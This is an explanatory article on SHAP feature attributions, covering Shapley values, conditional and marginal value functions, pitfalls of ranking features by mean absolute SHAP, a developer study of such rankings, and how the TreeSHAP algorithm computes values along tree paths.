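# Global feature importance from averaged SHAP values: TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and known pitfalls

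## What is a SHAP value?

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a method for explaining the individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input a number, called its SHAP value, and these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, basing it on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Practitioners often rank a model's inputs by averaging the absolute SHAP values over many rows of data, and much of what is right or wrong with such a ranking results from how the individual values are calculated.

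Here, a model is a function f that takes a row x of M numbers, called features, and returns one number, the prediction f(x). The row might describe a patient by age, temperature and blood pressure. In a linear model, each feature has a single weight that shows how the prediction changes with that feature. An ensemble of a thousand decision trees has no such weights, so SHAP uses Shapley's rule to measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

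### Players, coalitions and orders of arrival

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value v(S) for every group, or coalition, S of those players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. If employee i joins a coalition S already at work, profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S. This amount usually depends on who is in S. A cashier adds nothing to a bakery's profit when no one else is there, but adds a good deal when a baker has made bread to sell, so it is not obvious how much of the full staff's profit the cashier should get.

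Shapley's answer was to let the players arrive one at a time, credit each with the change in value on arrival, and average the credit over all M! possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

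where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of its members.

The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the players arrive in random order. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the M − |S| − 1 players after i can arrive in (M − |S| − 1)! orders. The product of these two numbers, divided by the M! possible orders of all the players, gives the probability. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two one-member coalitions 1/6, and the coalition of both other players 1/3. Each coalition size therefore has the same total weight, 1/M, however many coalitions of that size there are. The Banzhaf value, one alternative, weights every coalition equally and gives different answers.

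Four conditions justify Shapley's weights. The shares must add up to the value of the full group (efficiency), players who contribute equally to every coalition must get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who never changes the value must get nothing (dummy). When two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of that player's shares in the two games (additivity). Shapley proved that only the rule with his weights meets all four. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the argument. In a game that pays 1 if everyone in some set T is present and 0 otherwise, players outside T get nothing by the dummy condition, and those inside must split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines the shares in every game.

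### What it means for a feature to be missing

To apply this to a prediction, we treat the features as the players and the prediction as what the full group produces. Smaller groups are harder to handle because a trained model generally needs a complete row, so it can't be run on a patient's temperature alone. We therefore need a rule for the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. This rule is the value function, and most papers use one of two versions.

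The conditional value function, also called observational, fills in the missing features as they tend to occur alongside the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

Here X is a random row of data, and xₛ stands for the values that the row under explanation has for the features in S. The marginal value function, also called interventional, draws the missing features X₋ₛ from the data without regard to the known ones:

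v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ]

The name "interventional" comes from causal inference. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, read the formula as the average output when someone sets the inputs in S by hand and lets the others vary as they normally do. The intervention changes the numbers that enter the program, not the patient.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves that the conditional and marginal value functions agree when the features are independent, because the known features then carry no information about the missing ones. When the features are dependent, the two functions can differ widely. Suppose a model returns 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else, and half of all patients have both symptoms while the other half have neither. If we know only that a patient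 has a fever, the conditional value is 80, because every patient with a fever also has a cough. The marginal value is 40, because it averages over the cough status of all patients, and only half of them have a cough.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function, which is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which few people in any dataset will share exactly. Conditioning on several features may leave no matching row except the one being explained. In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee therefore assumed that features are independent and used the marginal expectation instead. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator from that paper, as a method that is defined conditionally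 but computed marginally. Researchers disagree about which function should be used, and the choice matters in practice when features are correlated.

Either way, something must stand in for the missing features, and this is called the baseline. It can be a single reference row x′, such as a patient with no symptoms. Then v(S) is the model's output for a hybrid row that takes the features in S from x and the others from x′. More often, the baseline is a set of rows called the background data, usually some or all of the training set. The marginal value function is then the model's mean output over hybrid rows, one built from each background row. When no feature is known, the hybrid rows are the background rows themselves, and the mean output over them is the base value, from which SHAP values are measured.

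### A tree with two symptoms

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a decision tree that returns 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, fever and cough are independent and the choice between value functions does not matter. One patient in four then gets an 80, so the base value is 80/4 = 20.

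For the patient with both symptoms, if only the fever is known, there is an even chance of a cough as well, so v(fever) = 40. Likewise, v(cough) = 40. With both known, the value is 80. If fever is added first, it raises the value from 20 to 40, a contribution of 20. If it is added second, it raises the value from 40 to 80, a contribution of 40. Fever's SHAP value is the average of the two, 30. Cough also gets 30, and 20 + 30 + 30 = 80.

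For a patient with fever and no cough, the prediction is 0, so the two SHAP values must sum to −20. Adding fever first again raises the value by 20. Adding it second changes nothing, because the output is 0 without a cough, so fever's SHAP value is 10. The missing cough lowers the value from 20 to 0 if added first and from 40 to 0 if added second, so its SHAP value is −30. The same method gives the values for the other two patients.

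| Fever | Cough | Prediction | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| yes | no | 0 | 10 | −30 |
| no | yes | 0 | −30 | 10 |
| no | no | 0 | −10 | −10 |

In every row, the prediction equals 20 plus the two SHAP values. Three of the patients have the same prediction, but each has a different explanation. Fever has a SHAP value for each patient, not a single overall value.

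SHAP values also depend on the baseline used for comparison. If the patient with both symptoms is compared with a single symptom-free patient, the base value falls to 0 and each symptom gets 40 points. Compared with a patient who has only a cough, fever gets all 80 points and cough gets 0. Compared with a patient who has only a fever, cough gets 80 and fever gets 0. Compared with another patient who has both, each symptom gets 0. The average for fever over these four baselines is (40 + 80 + 0 + 0)/4 = 30, which is the figure in the table. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, marginal SHAP values are the average of the values computed against each background row separately.

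Lundberg and colleagues also tested this tree example on 34 people recruited online. They told participants that fever and cough together had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80 and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This is mild support for SHAP values at best, because the two symptoms have identical roles in this tree and any rule that treats them alike would split the points equally.

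### The 2017 theorem

Lundberg and Lee justified the Shapley formula by three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and a row's SHAP values sum to the prediction for that row. Missingness means that a feature absent from the row being explained gets a SHAP value of zero, which has little effect in a table where every row is complete. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition under a new model as under the old one, its SHAP value must not decrease.

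An earlier method for trees, named after its inventor Saabas, violates consistency. It follows a patient down the tree and credits each split's feature with the change in expected output. In the tree above, which splits on fever first, a patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough. Lundberg and colleagues then add 10 points to the output whenever the patient has a cough. Cough now matters more, so it becomes the first split, but its credit drops from 40 to 25. Its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35, while that of fever stays at 30.

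According to the theorem, the Shapley formula is the only way of dividing up a prediction that has all three properties, but the printed version has two faults, both easy to repair. The first is a missing symmetry requirement. Lundberg and Lee adapted a result that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985, which requires symmetry, and argued that this requirement was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) works out another in detail. The idea is to fix one order of arrival, say fever always before cough, and credit each feature with its contribution in that order alone. For the patient with both symptoms this gives 20 and 40. The shares add up and satisfy consistency, but they treat two interchangeable symptoms differently. The second fault, which van Batenburg also found, is that the weights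 in the 2017 statement of the theorem are wrong: in a small example with three features, the shares sum to 1 where they should sum to 2. The theorem holds with symmetry added and the weights corrected, and few people would object to requiring symmetry.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes a given value function, v. Once v is fixed, only one way of dividing up the prediction satisfies the three properties. But the properties don't help to choose between the conditional and marginal functions, or between sets of background data, and each choice has its own unique SHAP values. The uniqueness result does rule out methods like Saabas's, so Sundararajan and Najmi seem to go too far in saying that this multiplicity makes the result meaningless. However, it cannot show that a particular set of SHAP values is the correct explanation of a prediction, though people cite it as if it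 could.

### Linear models, and the cost of everything else

For one kind of model the whole calculation collapses. Let f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, and use the marginal value function. When feature i joins a coalition, its background mean x̄ᵢ gives way to its actual value xᵢ, and the expected output changes by the same amount whichever features are already known. All the marginal contributions are equal, so there is nothing to average:

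φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

If a risk score rises by 2 points per year of age, the background patients are 50 on average and the patient in question is 60, the SHAP value of age is 20. For a patient of exactly 50 it is 0, however large the weight. The base value is b + Σ wⱼx̄ⱼ, the output at the background means. (Lundberg and Lee print it as b alone, which is correct only if the weighted means sum to zero, as they do when every feature has mean zero.)

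Most models have no such shortcut, so the formula requires the value of every coalition. With M features there are 2ᴹ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten features, about a million for twenty and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Each value is itself an average over the background data, so explaining a single prediction with twenty features and 100 background rows takes about 105 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact evaluation at around 20 features.

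Some models have no known efficient algorithm for computing exact SHAP values. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov et al., 2020) proved that with independent features, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output. That is easy for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. (The result for logistic regression concerns the predicted probability; on the log-odds scale the model is linear and the formula above applies.) *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan et al., 2025) extended this work to the marginal value function. It gave efficient exact algorithms for decision trees and for ensembles that add up the outputs of their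 trees, and proved hardness for several kinds of neural network, even with a single reference row as the baseline. These are worst-case results, and exact computation can still be practical for a network with few features, since eight features give only 256 coalitions. With more features, the usual choices are TreeSHAP, which exploits the structure of trees, and KernelSHAP, which runs a weighted regression on a sample of the coalitions and works for any model.

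## How are SHAP values averaged into a ranking of features?

Explaining every row of a dataset produces a table of SHAP values, with one row per prediction and one column per feature. SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, presents the usual summary of this table: drop the signs and average each column. For feature i and n rows, the mean absolute SHAP value is

Iᵢ = (1/n) Σ |φᵢ(x)|

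where the sum runs over the rows x. Sorting the features by this number gives the global SHAP ranking. The bar plot in the Python package SHAP shows the same average, taken over whatever rows the user supplies.

In the fever-and-cough table, fever has SHAP values of 30, 10, −30 and −10, so its score is (30 + 10 + 30 + 10)/4 = 20. Cough has the same four values in a different order, so it also scores 20. The score is in the units of the model's output, so fever shifts a prediction up or down by 20 points on average.

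Unlike the SHAP values of a single row, these scores do not sum to a meaningful total. The four predictions lie 60, 20, 20 and 20 points from the base value, an average of 30, but the two scores sum to 40. The sum is larger because fever and cough have opposite effects for two of the four patients, and these effects no longer partly cancel once the signs are dropped.

### Why the signs are dropped

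If we keep the signs, both averages are 0. The same happens in every model under the conditional value function, as long as the rows follow the distribution that defines it. Since v(S) is the average prediction over the rows that share the known values, averaging it over all rows gives the overall average prediction (the base value), whichever features S contains. Adding a feature to S therefore doesn't change v(S) on average, so each feature's signed SHAP values average to zero.

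The marginal value function gives the same result when the background data are the rows being explained, though for a different reason. Comparing the patient who has both symptoms with the symptom-free patient gives fever 40 points, and reversing the comparison gives it −40. An average over all pairs of rows includes every comparison in both directions, so the positive and negative values cancel.

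A nonzero signed average therefore reflects a difference between the explained rows and the baseline. In a linear model, it equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in the explained rows and its mean in the background data. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) compares two scores for choosing which parts of a time series to keep. The first is the absolute value of the average signed attribution, which gives less weight to features whose attributions have mixed signs. The second is the average of the absolute attributions. Both worked in the paper's experiments, but the first would be zero for every feature if it used SHAP values with the explained rows as the background data.

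### The second fever-and-cough tree

Lundberg and colleagues made the original case for averaging SHAP values in 2018, arguing that the older importance scores for trees could rank features wrongly. They used the modified tree described earlier, which adds 10 points for a cough whether or not the patient has a fever. Half the patients have a cough, so the base value rises by 5, to 25. Cough's SHAP value rises by 5 for patients with a cough and falls by 5 for the rest, while fever's values stay the same.

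| Fever | Cough | Prediction | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 90 | 30 | 35 |
| yes | no | 0 | 10 | −35 |
| no | yes | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| no | no | 0 | −10 | −15 |

Fever still scores 20, and cough now scores (35 + 35 + 15 + 15)/4 = 25. This order is right because the two symptoms have the same effect in the original rule and cough has an extra effect.

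Two common scores for trees rank fever first. The first, called gain, adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the training error. Suppose equal numbers of patients reach each leaf and their true outcomes match its prediction. The modified tree starts with a mean squared error of 1,425. Its first split, on cough, reduces the error to 800, a gain of 625. The fever splits below remove the remaining 800, so fever has the higher gain. In the original tree, which splits on fever first, fever's gain is 400 and cough's is 800, so making cough more important lowered its gain and doubled fever's.

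The second score, split count, is the number of times the tree splits on a feature. The original tree splits once on fever and then on cough in both branches. The modified tree splits once on cough and then on fever in both branches, so cough drops from two splits to one even though its effect is larger. Both scores depend on a feature's position in the tree. When a rule requires both symptoms, most of its benefit appears only at the second split, and gain assigns all of that benefit to the feature used there.

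This is a real fault in gain and split count, which practitioners still use, but it is a weaker argument for SHAP in particular. Lundberg and colleagues found that permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows when a feature's values are shuffled, also ranks cough first. The consistency theorem concerns signed SHAP values for single rows, so it does not guarantee that the average of their absolute values rises whenever a feature comes to matter more.

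### Rare large effects

Suppose one feature has a SHAP value of 10 or −10 in 1% of rows and 0 in all the others. The feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.1. A second feature with a value of 0.2 or −0.2 in every row has a mean absolute value of 0.2 and ranks higher, although its effect on each prediction is too small to notice.

Root-mean-square averaging reverses the order. It squares the SHAP values, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives √(0.01 × 100) = 1.0 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. When the signed values average to zero, the result is their standard deviation. *CIMLA* (Dibaeinia and Sinha, 2023) uses this method to look for changes in gene regulation between two groups, such as people with and without Alzheimer's disease. It trains one model per group, takes the difference between a feature's SHAP values under the two models for each sample,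 and reports the root mean square of the differences.

The right average depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what drives most predictions has good reason to prefer the mean absolute value, since a few data-entry errors can inflate a root mean square. But someone checking a medical model for dangerous behavior in unusual patients should worry more about the first feature than the second.

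Plotting all the SHAP values avoids having to choose how to average them. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model of the risk of death on a US health survey from the early 1970s. The data had 79 features for 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom were recorded as having died by 1992. Beside the usual bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values, they drew a beeswarm plot, in which each feature has its own line and each person is a dot on it, placed according to the feature's SHAP value for that person. The dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values, and each dot's color shows whether the feature itself is high or low for that person.

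Many of the medical tests had short bars but long tails of dots to the right, because they made little difference to most people's predicted risk but raised it sharply for a few. The tails for rare effects ran only to the right. Lundberg and colleagues interpret this to mean that there are many ways to die abnormally early but few ways to live abnormally long. An earlier, smaller model of the same survey, in the 2018 paper, also showed this pattern for systolic blood pressure, which had a large effect only for the minority of people with high blood pressure.

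A beeswarm plot can still miss a feature that matters a great deal to very few people. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, it shows ten features by default, chosen by mean absolute SHAP value, which favors broad average impact over rare, large impacts. The documentation suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead, which brings features with rare, large impacts to the top but makes each feature's rank depend on a single row.

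Some researchers report several summaries together. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score responses according to human preferences, gives each feature's mean absolute SHAP value and the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, which shows the direction of the effect. It also gives the harmonic mean of the feature's ranks across rows, which favors features that are sometimes dominant. A feature that ranks first in half the rows and tenth in the rest gets about 1.8, ahead of one that always ranks second and gets 2. However, *φ-Table* (2025) describes the common global report as still a ranking by size, without a statistical summary of direction, uncertainty or stability.

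### Cancellation inside a SHAP value

Effects can also cancel before SHAP values are averaged over rows. Each SHAP value is itself an average over the orders in which features can be added, and a feature may raise the prediction in some orders and lower it in others.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give the example of the function x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. With the marginal value function, the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂ − 0.3. This is 0 for a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, because SHAP averages two effects that cancel. Adding x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output by 0.4, and adding it after x₂ lowers the output by 0.4.

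Hiabu and colleagues describe the same cancellation by splitting the function into main effects, which each depend on one feature, and interactions, which depend on several. A feature's marginal SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, so it gets half of a two-way interaction and a third of a three-way one. In this row, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, which sum to zero. They call this zero misleading because, although it is a correct Shapley average, it does not mean that the model ignores x₁ for this row.

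A simpler version of the example shows the effect on the ranking. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the function x₁ + x₂, each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1. If we add the interaction 2·x₁·x₂, the SHAP value of x₁ becomes 2 or −2 when x₂ = 1, and 0 when x₂ = −1, so its mean absolute value is still 1. The same holds for x₂. Both scores stay the same even though the interaction reverses the effect of x₁ in half the rows.

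When features are independent, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is never smaller than the average size of its main effect, because at any fixed value of the feature, its interaction shares average to zero over the other features. Cancellation can therefore hide a feature's interactions but not its main effect. This lower bound is not guaranteed when features are correlated.

Hiabu and colleagues propose taking absolute values before adding the parts, which raises each score in the simpler example from 1 to 2. They also suggest reporting main effects and interactions separately. In a model of bicycle rentals, this showed that the working-day feature had no main effect and mattered only in combination with other features, mainly the hour. The number of parts grows exponentially with the order of the interactions, so exact calculation is practical only when the model combines a few features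 at a time. Hiabu and colleagues also acknowledge that their score lacks axioms like those that support Shapley values.

### Log-odds or probability

A classifier's SHAP values depend on whether its output is expressed as log-odds or as a probability, and the resulting feature rankings can differ. Many classifiers first compute the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and then convert them to a probability p. A given change in log-odds changes the probability most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to about 98%.

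For example, suppose a model's log-odds are the sum of independent contributions from two features. The first feature contributes 8 or −8, equally often, in a tenth of the rows and 0 in the rest. The second contributes 0.6 or −0.6, equally often, in every row. In log-odds, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first feature ranks higher. In probability, they are about 0.06 and 0.13, so the second feature ranks higher, although the model and the rows are the same. The order changes because a probability must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits the effect of the first feature's rare, large contributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show the order of the important features changing in this way between two plots of one tree model.

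Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how global scores differ between log-odds and probability, using simulations with two independent, normally distributed features and a million rows. When the first feature's contribution to the log-odds had five times the spread of the second's, its global score was 5.00 times as large in log-odds and 6.41 times as large in probability. The first feature ranked first on both scales. The ratio was the same on both scales when the log-odds varied very little, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is nearly straight over a short range.

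Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that someone will use, such as the probability for estimating how many loans will default or the yes-or-no decision for accepting applications. This seems right, and a published ranking should at least state its scale.

### Which rows go into the average

In the original fever-and-cough table, the two symptoms tie at 20. If we average only over the patients with a fever, fever scores (30 + 10)/2 = 20 and cough scores (30 + 30)/2 = 30. Among the patients without a fever, fever still scores 20 but cough scores 10. Cough therefore ranks above fever in the first group and below it in the second, even though the model and each patient's SHAP values have not changed.

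In a linear model, a feature's score is the size of its weight times the average distance between its values and their background mean. A feature with a large weight therefore scores close to zero if its values hardly vary from that mean. With a risk model that adds 2 points per year of age, age will rank higher in a sample of all adults than in a sample of people born in the same decade, if each sample serves as its own background data.

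A ranking therefore describes a model on a particular population. SHAP can draw separate bars for different groups of rows, which makes it easy to check whether the same ranking holds for each group. Practitioners also differ on whether to average over the rows that trained the model. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of particles that carry drugs to organs other than the liver, averages over held-out test rows, while many tools and tutorials use the training set.

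### "Summarize with Caution"

In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, including SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg, studied how developers use these rankings. In 2020 they interviewed ten developers with experience of interpretability tools, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, to check that a model relied on sensible features, to decide what to examine next or to explain the model to others. Several already knew that the average could hide rare but influential features.

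Okeson and colleagues compared four ways of ranking features from the same SHAP values. They ranked features by mean absolute value, by range (lowest SHAP value to highest), by typical range (5th percentile to 95th), and by the share of rows in which a feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values.

They applied all four to a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, with a score of 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours scored 0.43 but were among the top three for 34%. In a second model, which predicted mortality, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large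 typical range, so a few outliers may explain the red cell count's large range.

Seven of the ten developers returned for the main study, an interview of about an hour. Four saw the income model and three, who worked with medical data, saw the mortality model. Each first received a notebook with the usual ranking, a beeswarm plot and a scatter plot for every feature. They explained what they thought the model had learned, how they would describe it to someone outside the field and what they would do next to debug it. They then did the same with a second notebook, which added the three other rankings.

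Five of the seven participants used the extra rankings to find features whose position changed from one ranking to another, which they treated as worth investigating. One traced capital gain's change in position to outliers in the data. Another noticed diastolic blood pressure in the top-three ranking and found patients with readings below 20, which are probably missing or mistyped values. Three participants looked for features that ranked high every time, such as age, so that they could name those with more confidence.

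Participants also became less sure that they understood the model. One, shown four plots, said "I'm not sure which one to trust." Okeson and colleagues had hoped to reduce participants' confidence, which they considered excessive. The beeswarm plot in the first notebook already contained most of the information, but participants had still based their answers on the few features at the top of the bar chart. Participants' main complaint was time, and some doubted that they would compare four rankings under ordinary work pressure.

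The study covered only seven experienced users and two models, so its findings may not hold for developers in general. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so being asked the same questions twice may have caused some of the new doubt. The study also did not test whether participants' second answers were more accurate than their first. The changes in the rankings do not depend on the interviews, and anyone who has already computed the SHAP values can check for such changes with almost no extra computation.

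## How does TreeSHAP compute SHAP values from the paths of a tree?

A trained decision tree already contains most of the information needed to compute Shapley values. Each internal node stores a feature and a threshold, and each leaf stores an output. Most tree libraries also store the cover of every node, which is the number of training rows that reached it. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses these covers in place of background data when a feature is missing.

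### The slow recursion

To find the value v(S) of a coalition S for a given row, we start at the root. If a node splits on a feature in S, we follow the row's branch to the next node. If it splits on a feature outside S, we evaluate both children and average the results, weighting each child by its share of the node's cover. At a leaf, we return the leaf's output.

Suppose the fever-and-cough tree was trained on 100 patients, 25 with each combination of symptoms. The root splits on fever, sending 50 patients down each branch, and both children split on cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the coalition containing only cough leaves fever missing, so the recursion follows both branches at the root and weights each by 1/2. Cough is known, so the fever branch returns 80 and the other returns 0, which gives v(cough) = 40. The recursion also gives v(fever) = 40, a base value of 20 and a full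 prediction of 80. These are the values used earlier, so the Shapley formula again gives each symptom 30.

The recursion is easy to program but slow. One evaluation may visit every leaf, and the Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition. With T trees, at most L leaves per tree and M features, the running time for one row is O(TL2ᴹ), ignoring constant factors. (Lundberg and colleagues (2019) give O(TLM2ᴹ), which is the time needed to re-evaluate the coalitions for each feature instead of storing their values.) For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and 20 features, TL2ᴹ is about 67 billion steps per row. With the 79 features of the mortality model described earlier, it is about 4 × 10²⁸.

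### A small game at every leaf

The fast algorithm computes how much each leaf adds to the value of each coalition, one leaf at a time. For a coalition S, the recursion gives the leaf a weight equal to a product of factors, one for each feature on the path from the root.

If feature j is known, its factor is oⱼ, which is 1 if the row passes every split on j along the path and 0 if it fails any of them. If feature j is missing, its factor is zⱼ, the fraction of the cover that continues toward the leaf where the path splits on j. The leaf therefore contributes

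v_leaf(S) = (leaf output) × ∏ oⱼ × ∏ zⱼ

where the first product runs over the path features in S and the second over the path features outside S. For the patient with both symptoms, the leaf with output 80 has o = 1 and z = 1/2 for each symptom. When only cough is known, it contributes 80 × 1 × 1/2 = 40, as before. Adding the contributions of all the leaves gives v(S).

Each leaf thus defines a small cooperative game. By the additivity condition, a feature's SHAP value for the whole tree is the sum of its values in the leaf games, and its SHAP value for an ensemble is the sum over the trees. A feature that does not appear on a leaf's path never changes that leaf's contribution, so its value in that game is zero and we can leave it out. In a tree of depth 6, each leaf game has at most six players, even if the model has thousands of features.

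This shortcut works only for an output that is a sum over trees. In a boosted classifier, the tree outputs usually add up to the log-odds, so path-dependent TreeSHAP explains the log-odds. Lundberg and colleagues give a separate algorithm for transformed outputs such as the probability, which needs background data.

### EXTEND and UNWIND

When feature i joins a coalition, its factor changes from zᵢ to oᵢ, so the leaf's contribution changes by

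(leaf output) × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × (the factors of the other path features).

The SHAP value is the average of the last part over all coalitions of the other features, using Shapley's weights. A path with 20 other features has about a million such coalitions. But a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size, so we can add up the products of all coalitions of the same size and keep one total per size, or 21 totals in this example.

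TreeSHAP updates these totals as it moves down the tree, using an operation called EXTEND. When a path gains a feature, every existing coalition gives rise to two. One leaves the new feature out, so its size stays the same and its product is multiplied by z. The other includes it, so its size grows by one and its product is multiplied by o. Let wₖ be the total for coalitions of size k, already multiplied by the Shapley weight, and let d be the number of features on the path, counting the new one. Then

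new wₖ = z × wₖ × (d − k)/(d + 1) + o × wₖ₋₁ × k/(d + 1)

The fractions adjust the Shapley weights to the longer path. These weights are for a game of d + 1 players, which are the d features on the path and the one about to be added.

For the leaf with output 80, we begin with a single total of 1 for the empty coalition. Extending the path by fever gives totals of 1/4 and 1/2, for sizes 0 and 1. Extending it by cough gives 1/12, 1/6 and 1/3, for sizes 0, 1 and 2. (The EXTEND listing printed in 2019 is off by one. Its two fractions are (d − k − 1)/d and k/d, with which the first step would give 0 and 1.)

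At the leaf, the algorithm needs the coalitions that do not already contain fever. A second operation, UNWIND, reverses the extension for one feature. Removing fever leaves the totals for a path with only cough on it, 1/4 and 1/2, which sum to 3/4. Fever's SHAP value is then 80 × (1 − 1/2) × 3/4 = 30. The order in which features join the path does not affect the totals, so UNWIND can remove any feature, not just the last one added.

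A path may also split on the same feature twice. Suppose it first requires an age over 40, which half the rows satisfy, and later an age over 60, which a fifth of the rows reaching that node satisfy. Age still counts as one player, because treating the splits as two players would create impossible coalitions in which age is known at one split and missing at the other. If age is missing, TreeSHAP multiplies the leaf's weight by both fractions, so z = 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. If age is known, o is 1 only for a row that passes both splits. At the second split, TreeSHAP unwinds the first factor for age and extends the path again with the combined factor.

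### What the fast algorithm costs

Let D be the depth of the deepest tree, counted in splits from root to leaf. EXTEND and UNWIND each take at most about D steps. TreeSHAP calls EXTEND once per node, and at each leaf it calls UNWIND once for each of up to D features. The UNWIND calls dominate the running time, which is O(TLD²) per row for T trees with at most L leaves each.

In the example with 1,000 trees of 64 leaves, the depth is 6 if the trees are balanced, so TLD² is about 2.3 million. This is roughly 29,000 times smaller than the figure for the slow recursion with 20 features. The number of features no longer multiplies the running time, but large trees can still take a long time. Going from full trees of depth 6 to full trees of depth 12 gives 64 times as many leaves and quadruples D², so the running time grows by a factor of 256.

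Lundberg and colleagues checked their code against the slow recursion on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features.

### The same calculation as an integral

There is a shorter way to write a leaf's SHAP values. Imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as Shapley's formula requires. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature j has already arrived with probability t. Its factor is oⱼ if it has arrived and zⱼ if it has not, which averages to zⱼ + t(oⱼ − zⱼ). Because the arrivals are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Averaging over the arrival time of feature i gives

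φᵢ = (leaf output) × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∏ [zⱼ + t(oⱼ − zⱼ)] dt

where the product runs over the other features on the path. The idea goes back to work by Guillermo Owen in 1972. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, prove the formula for any game in which each player contributes one factor when present and another when absent.

At the leaf with output 80, the only feature besides fever is cough, whose average factor is 1/2 + t/2. The integral of this factor from 0 to 1 is 3/4, so the leaf contributes 80 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 30 to fever's SHAP value. The other leaves have output 0, so they contribute nothing.

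The formula also works for leaves the row does not reach. A patient with fever but no cough has o = 0 for cough at the same leaf. Fever then gets 80 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 10, and cough gets 80 × (−1/2) × 3/4 = −30. Both values match the earlier table, even though this patient's own leaf has output 0.

### Faster versions

TreeSHAP spends most of its time calling UNWIND for every feature at every leaf. Several later algorithms compute the same SHAP values with less of this work.

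Jilei Yang's Fast TreeSHAP, from 2021, comes in two versions. The first still takes O(TLD²) time per row, but with smaller constant factors. The second computes and stores everything about a tree that does not depend on the row. According to *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022), each row then takes only O(TLD) time, but the preparation takes O(TL2ᴰD) time and the stored table has on the order of 2ᴰ entries per leaf. Ignoring constant factors, the second version becomes faster overall after about 13 rows at depth 6 and about 4,400 rows at depth 16. It can run out of memory before reaching that point. In a test by Yu and colleagues on superconductor data, it had to fall back to the first version at depth 18.

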